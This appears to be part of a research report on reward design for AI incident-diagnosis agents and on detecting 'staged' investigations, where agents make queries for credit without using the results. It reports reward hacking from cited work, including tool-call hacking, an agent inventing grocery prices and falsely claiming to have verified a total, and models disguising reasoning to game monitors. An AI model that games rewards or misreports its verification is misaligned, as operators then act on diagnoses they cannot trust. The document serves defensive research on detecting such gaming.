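Under an outcome reward with a query penalty, guessing earns more reward than investigating, and staging an investigation earns the least. The three evidence rewards make investigating earn the most, but they also make staging earn more than guessing. An agent that starts by guessing can therefore increase its reward by adding queries even before it has learned to interpret the results.

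The additive reward is the most vulnerable to staged investigations. Adding the queries raises the agent's reward by 0.70, and learning to use the results raises it by only another 0.20. Under the conditional bonus, adding the queries raises the reward by 0.30 and learning to use the results raises it by another 0.40, because the agent gets evidence credit only when its answer is right.

All of these differences between staging and investigating come from the 20-point difference in accuracy. If reading the evidence does not make the agent more accurate, every reward in the table scores staging and investigating equally. This can happen when the symptom already reveals the cause, as it did for GPT-5 on renamed columns, or when the agent cannot interpret what it reads.

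Even a 20-point difference in accuracy is hard to detect in a small group of attempts. If six attempts in a group of 12 are staged and six are real investigations, the staged ones will produce at least as many correct answers as the real ones in about a third of groups. Training will still favor real investigation on average, but the signal will be very noisy.

Staging may also take fewer queries than investigating. An investigator does not know in advance which facts will matter, so some queries lead nowhere. An agent that has learned what the grader credits might need only three, the average number of required facts in a Cloud-OpsBench case. Under the gate, staging would then earn a reward of 0.45 and investigating 0.50. If the builder doubled the penalty per query to discourage waste, staging would earn 0.30 and investigating 0.20.

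### Seeing the evidence without using it

Agents often fail to use what they observe, even when nobody has trained them to stage investigations. Qwen3-14B had complete evidence but answered wrongly in 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases, as mentioned earlier, and in 18.1% of TrainTicket cases. Those TrainTicket errors made up nearly half of the TrainTicket runs in which it had complete evidence. GPT-5 made this kind of error in only 1.5% of TrainTicket cases. Wang and colleagues describe agents that read the relevant telemetry or source code and still blamed an overloaded resource when the actual cause was a busy loop or an artificial delay.

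When the cause in DataTrace was an unenforced database rule, GPT-4o-mini blamed the tables where the symptom appeared. GPT-5-mini covered between 76% and 93% of the evidence path on average, depending on the pipeline, but named the rule in only 10% to 50% of runs. It often mistook the fault for ordinary duplicate data and blamed the table containing the duplicates.

Kwok and colleagues also found that agents reached more reference steps than they justified, for every model on every pipeline. On three test pipelines, the difference averaged 23 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 points for GPT-5. On pipelines built from real database schemas, it was 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-5. A language model judged the justifications, so the small differences between models may not mean much.

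None of this establishes that the evidence was useless to the agents. The Cloud-OpsBench results can be rearranged to compare each model's accuracy on OnlineBoutique with and without complete evidence:

| Model | Accuracy with complete evidence | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% | 20% |

All three models were far more accurate when they had complete evidence. Part of the difference probably arises because some cases are easier both to investigate and to diagnose, so a builder should make this comparison within each fault type.

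The comparison is an easy way to check for staging during training. If an agent starts staging investigations, its accuracy with complete evidence should fall toward its accuracy without it, because the evidence no longer affects its answers. In the payoff example, accuracy with complete evidence would be 80% for an investigating agent and 60% for a staging one. A team that allows automatic repairs whenever the record is complete would therefore act on twice as many wrong diagnoses with the staging agent. An agent that reads evidence badly will also have low accuracy with complete evidence, so a fall during training is stronger evidence of staging than low accuracy at the start.

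### Hiding the evidence

Taking evidence away from an agent tests more directly whether the agent uses it. Kwok and colleagues did this with the restricted-access notices mentioned earlier, in a pilot on 55 DataTrace tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent got a notice the first time a query reached each object on the evidence path, and could then continue as it liked.

In the ordinary runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 17 correct diagnoses with enough evidence and 3 without enough. When the program hid the evidence, the agent named a different cause in 2 of the 17 tasks (12%) and in none of the 3.

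Hiding evidence gives an agent no reason to prefer another cause, so the agent may have needed the evidence in the other 15 tasks even though it named the same cause without it. If an agent suspects the exchange-rate table but cannot open it, the table is still its best answer. A careful engineer might name the same cause with less confidence, but the pilot compared only the named causes. The agent may also have found the same fact elsewhere, since the program did not remove every other source of it. Kwok and colleagues mention redundant evidence as a possible explanation but did not test it.

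The two changed answers are weak evidence in the other direction. Language models often give different answers when they repeat a task, and Kwok and colleagues did not repeat the runs with nothing hidden to measure how often this happens. If 12% of answers change between identical runs, the two changes are not evidence of anything. Because the sample is small, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 36% for supported answers and from zero to about 70% for unsupported answers.

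The pilot also says nothing about the effects of an evidence reward, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash had not been through that training.

### Changing what the evidence shows

Kwok and colleagues propose a stronger test in which the program substitutes data that points to a decoy. An agent that uses the evidence should then name the decoy, while one that has already decided should keep its original answer.

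In the slow-catalog case, the builder would leave the failure description and the latency alert unchanged. The source file the agent opens would no longer contain the three-second sleep, and other queries would show a network delay at the Pod. All the substituted results must agree, or the agent will see a contradiction that no real system would produce. The easiest way to get consistent results is to inject a network delay into the same system, adjust it until the first symptoms match, and store the responses. This also avoids edited text that an agent might recognize as artificial.

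Frozen snapshots make the test fairly cheap. The builder can save a run just before the agent makes any query whose result will change, then continue it ten times with the original data and ten times with the substituted data. Everything up to that point is identical, and the ten original continuations show how much the answer varies by chance. Three patterns are possible:

| Answers with original data | Answers with substituted data | Likely explanation |
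|---|---|---|
| Mostly code delay | Mostly network delay | The agent uses the evidence |
| Mostly code delay | Mostly code delay | The agent ignores or misreads the evidence |
| Mostly code delay | Mostly other causes | The agent notices the change but misreads it |

To interpret the middle row, the builder can show the agent only the substituted results and ask which fault they indicate. If the agent identifies the network delay from these results but keeps reporting a code delay in the full task, it is probably ignoring the evidence. If it cannot identify the network delay, it needs to learn to interpret such data, and a stricter evidence reward will not teach it how.

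A team should run this test before and after training. If an agent's coverage rises after training but it responds less to substituted data, that is strong evidence of staging, which a high coverage score cannot rule out.

### Whether training has produced staging

Staging has been predicted but so far not demonstrated in the training of diagnosis agents. Kwok and colleagues trained models on an evidence reward but did not test them by hiding or substituting evidence. They measured coverage, which would also rise if an agent staged its investigations.

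Some of their results suggest that the agents were not only staging investigations. On the mixed test, GRPO with the evidence bonus raised average coverage from 0.82 to 0.87. Accuracy also rose, which extra queries alone would not have caused. On renamed columns, most of the increase in coverage also appeared under outcome reward alone, which gives an agent no reason to stage an investigation.

The longer training loop is harder to interpret because it used the additive reward and the untrained model was already so accurate that using the evidence could improve accuracy only slightly. Average coverage rose from 0.46 before training to 0.55 in the final round. Some of that increase could be staging, but the published measurements aren't enough to determine whether it is.

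*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), which comes closest to diagnosis among the neighboring fields, trains a model on telecom problems that include choosing a diagnosis. It warns that a loosely defined process reward can give a model credit for mentioning relevant concepts, listing many possible causes or doing calculations unrelated to the chosen diagnosis. In its comparison, such a reward improved the model less than one tied to evidence from the task and fixed checks. This result fits the warning, but the smaller gain does not prove that the model learned to pad its answers.

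*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports behavior very like staging in agents that search the web and document collections, and calls it "tool-call hacking". The agent earns a high reward for well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. One recurring sign is that the agent comes to rely on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls. Another is that its reasoning or answers stay the same when the researchers meaningfully change the returned content.

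To measure the narrowing, Ma and colleagues calculate the entropy of the agent's tool use:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

Here pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the agent uses all the tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. With four tools, an agent that makes 85% of its calls to one and 5% to each of the others has an H of about 0.42. For DeepResearcher, an existing agent, H fell steadily during training.

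In incident diagnosis, this measure would flag an agent that overuses one tool but not one that follows a checklist. An agent that calls every tool once on every incident gets an H of 1, however little it learns from the results. A better sign of a checklist is that the agent's next query stays the same when the previous result changes. A builder can test this with the same saved runs.

The result for research agents does not apply directly here. Their training reward gave credit for the form of a tool call, while an evidence reward requires queries to return particular data, which is harder to achieve by accident. But an evidence reward also gives more direct credit for the queries themselves, so an agent has more reason to make them for that credit alone.

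### Penalizing waste without penalizing doubt

Penalizing low evidence precision to discourage agents from opening too much also penalizes agents that rule out alternatives. It may also fail to detect broad scanning. In the DataTrace pilot described above, the database setup scanned more widely than the code setup, but its precision was slightly higher, at 0.47 versus 0.43. In the payoff example, a penalty for each query hurt the investigator more than an agent that knew which three queries would earn credit.

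It is safer to penalize only calls that no honest investigation needs. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that write software and work in a command-line terminal. A language-model judge provides part of their process reward, and they warn that an agent may learn "ritualistic" behavior to satisfy it. For example, if a stage requires repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result, an agent could meet the requirement by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

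Their program therefore searches for patterns such as consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing. A flagged step gets a reward of −1 or less, even in a successful attempt, and avoiding these patterns earns no bonus.

They also limit how much the process reward can matter. An attempt earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. Completing a stage adds 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one, and failing a stage subtracts the same amount. Unflagged steps therefore earn 1.5 or 0.5 in a successful attempt and −0.8 or −1.2 in a failed one, so meeting the process requirements cannot raise the reward for a failed attempt above that for a successful one.

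The process reward applies only to groups in which no attempt succeeds or at least 75% succeed. This makes sense if the aim is to add a training signal where outcomes provide little, but it would work poorly for an agent that guesses. If half the attempts in a group succeeded by guessing, the agent would receive only the outcome reward, and training would reinforce the guessing.

An exact repeat of a query on a frozen snapshot always returns the same data, so it is easy to penalize. On a live system, an engineer may repeat a query to see whether a service has recovered, so the penalty should not apply to repeats made after time has passed or the system has changed.

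### Making the required evidence unpredictable

The builder should hide the list of required evidence from the agent, but the agent can still learn from its scores during training which queries tend to earn credit. If every routing case requires the Service configuration and the Pods' labels, the agent can learn to request those two items whenever traffic fails.

Varying the cases makes an investigation harder to stage. In one routing case the decisive fact might be in the gateway configuration, in another in the port mapping, and in a third in the Pods' labels. The faulty component should vary too, so that the agent has to use one result to decide where to look next. The variation has to come from real differences between faults, because honest investigations will also fail if the builder requires arbitrary facts just to surprise the agent.

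Some fault types should appear only in the final test. An agent that has memorized a checklist may get high coverage on the training faults, but its coverage should fall on new faults that require different queries. A fall in accuracy alone is weaker evidence of memorization, because an agent that does examine the evidence may also struggle to interpret an unfamiliar fault.

### Rewarding answers that follow the evidence

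Training can also include cases with substituted evidence. Each altered case and its original then form a pair with the same symptom, like the pairs described earlier for outcome reward.

This changes the incentives more than a stricter evidence check would. In the payoff example, suppose two causes with the same symptoms are equally common. A guess is then right 50% of the time, while a diagnosis from evidence is still right 80% of the time. Under the gate, staging earns 0.20 on average and investigating still earns 0.50. With four equally common causes, staging earns −0.05, so the agent would do better to make no queries. The evidence reward encourages the agent to examine the evidence, and the matched cases add a reason to base its diagnosis on what it finds.

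Ma and colleagues reward the use of evidence more directly. Each search result gets an identifier. Before reasoning further, the agent must state whether the last result was helpful and, if so, cite the parts it will use. A step earns 1 if the statement is correctly formatted and consistent, and cites real identifiers. Otherwise it earns −1.

An agent could satisfy this rule by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing, so the citation reward alone can't show that the agent used the evidence. Ma and colleagues add another reward to address this. When the agent has called a result helpful, the program degrades the evidence and measures how much the agent's estimate of its helpfulness changes, giving a larger reward if the estimate falls. They also reward final answers that agree with the cited evidence, and give correct answers more weight as training goes on.

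This approach doesn't need a second fault, so a builder who has nothing but recorded data can use it. But an agent could learn to notice degraded text without letting the evidence affect its diagnosis. Matched faults are better when the builder can inject them, because the reward then depends on getting the new cause right.

### Reading the runs that score well

Staged investigations are more likely to be found among the runs with the highest rewards than among the failed runs that developers naturally read. *AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026), which trains agents for a wide range of consumer and business tasks, describes an audit in which a language model classifies suspicious high-reward runs and looks for recurring patterns. The audit separates reward hacking from judge errors, faults in the test environment and grading criteria that are too loose.

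In one of its examples, an agent planning a purchase invented prices for groceries that were not listed and falsely claimed to have verified the total. In another, an agent choosing suppliers produced a plan that matched the best one, but it had not compared all the options or proved that it could skip any, so it had no basis for claiming the plan was optimal.

Each cause needs a different fix. If an empty tool result earned evidence credit, the builder should correct the condition on the returned data. If the agent opened the right file but contradicted it in the explanation, the agent probably either staged the investigation or misread the file, and a substitution test can help determine which.

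For a diagnosis agent, the sample should include both correct and wrong answers with complete evidence. A reader can look for a cause that the agent named before its first useful query and never questioned, or for an explanation that would fit the incident equally well without the cited data. Either sign is a reason to run a substitution test but doesn't prove staging, because the agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it.

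The results of such an audit should not go straight back into the reward. Ma and colleagues note that models can learn to disguise their reasoning or game a monitor that watches it. An agent that lost reward for sounding as if it had already decided might start to express doubt before giving the same answer. A builder can instead use the audit to repair the grader and add matched cases, and keep some substitution tests out of training to check whether the agent has changed.
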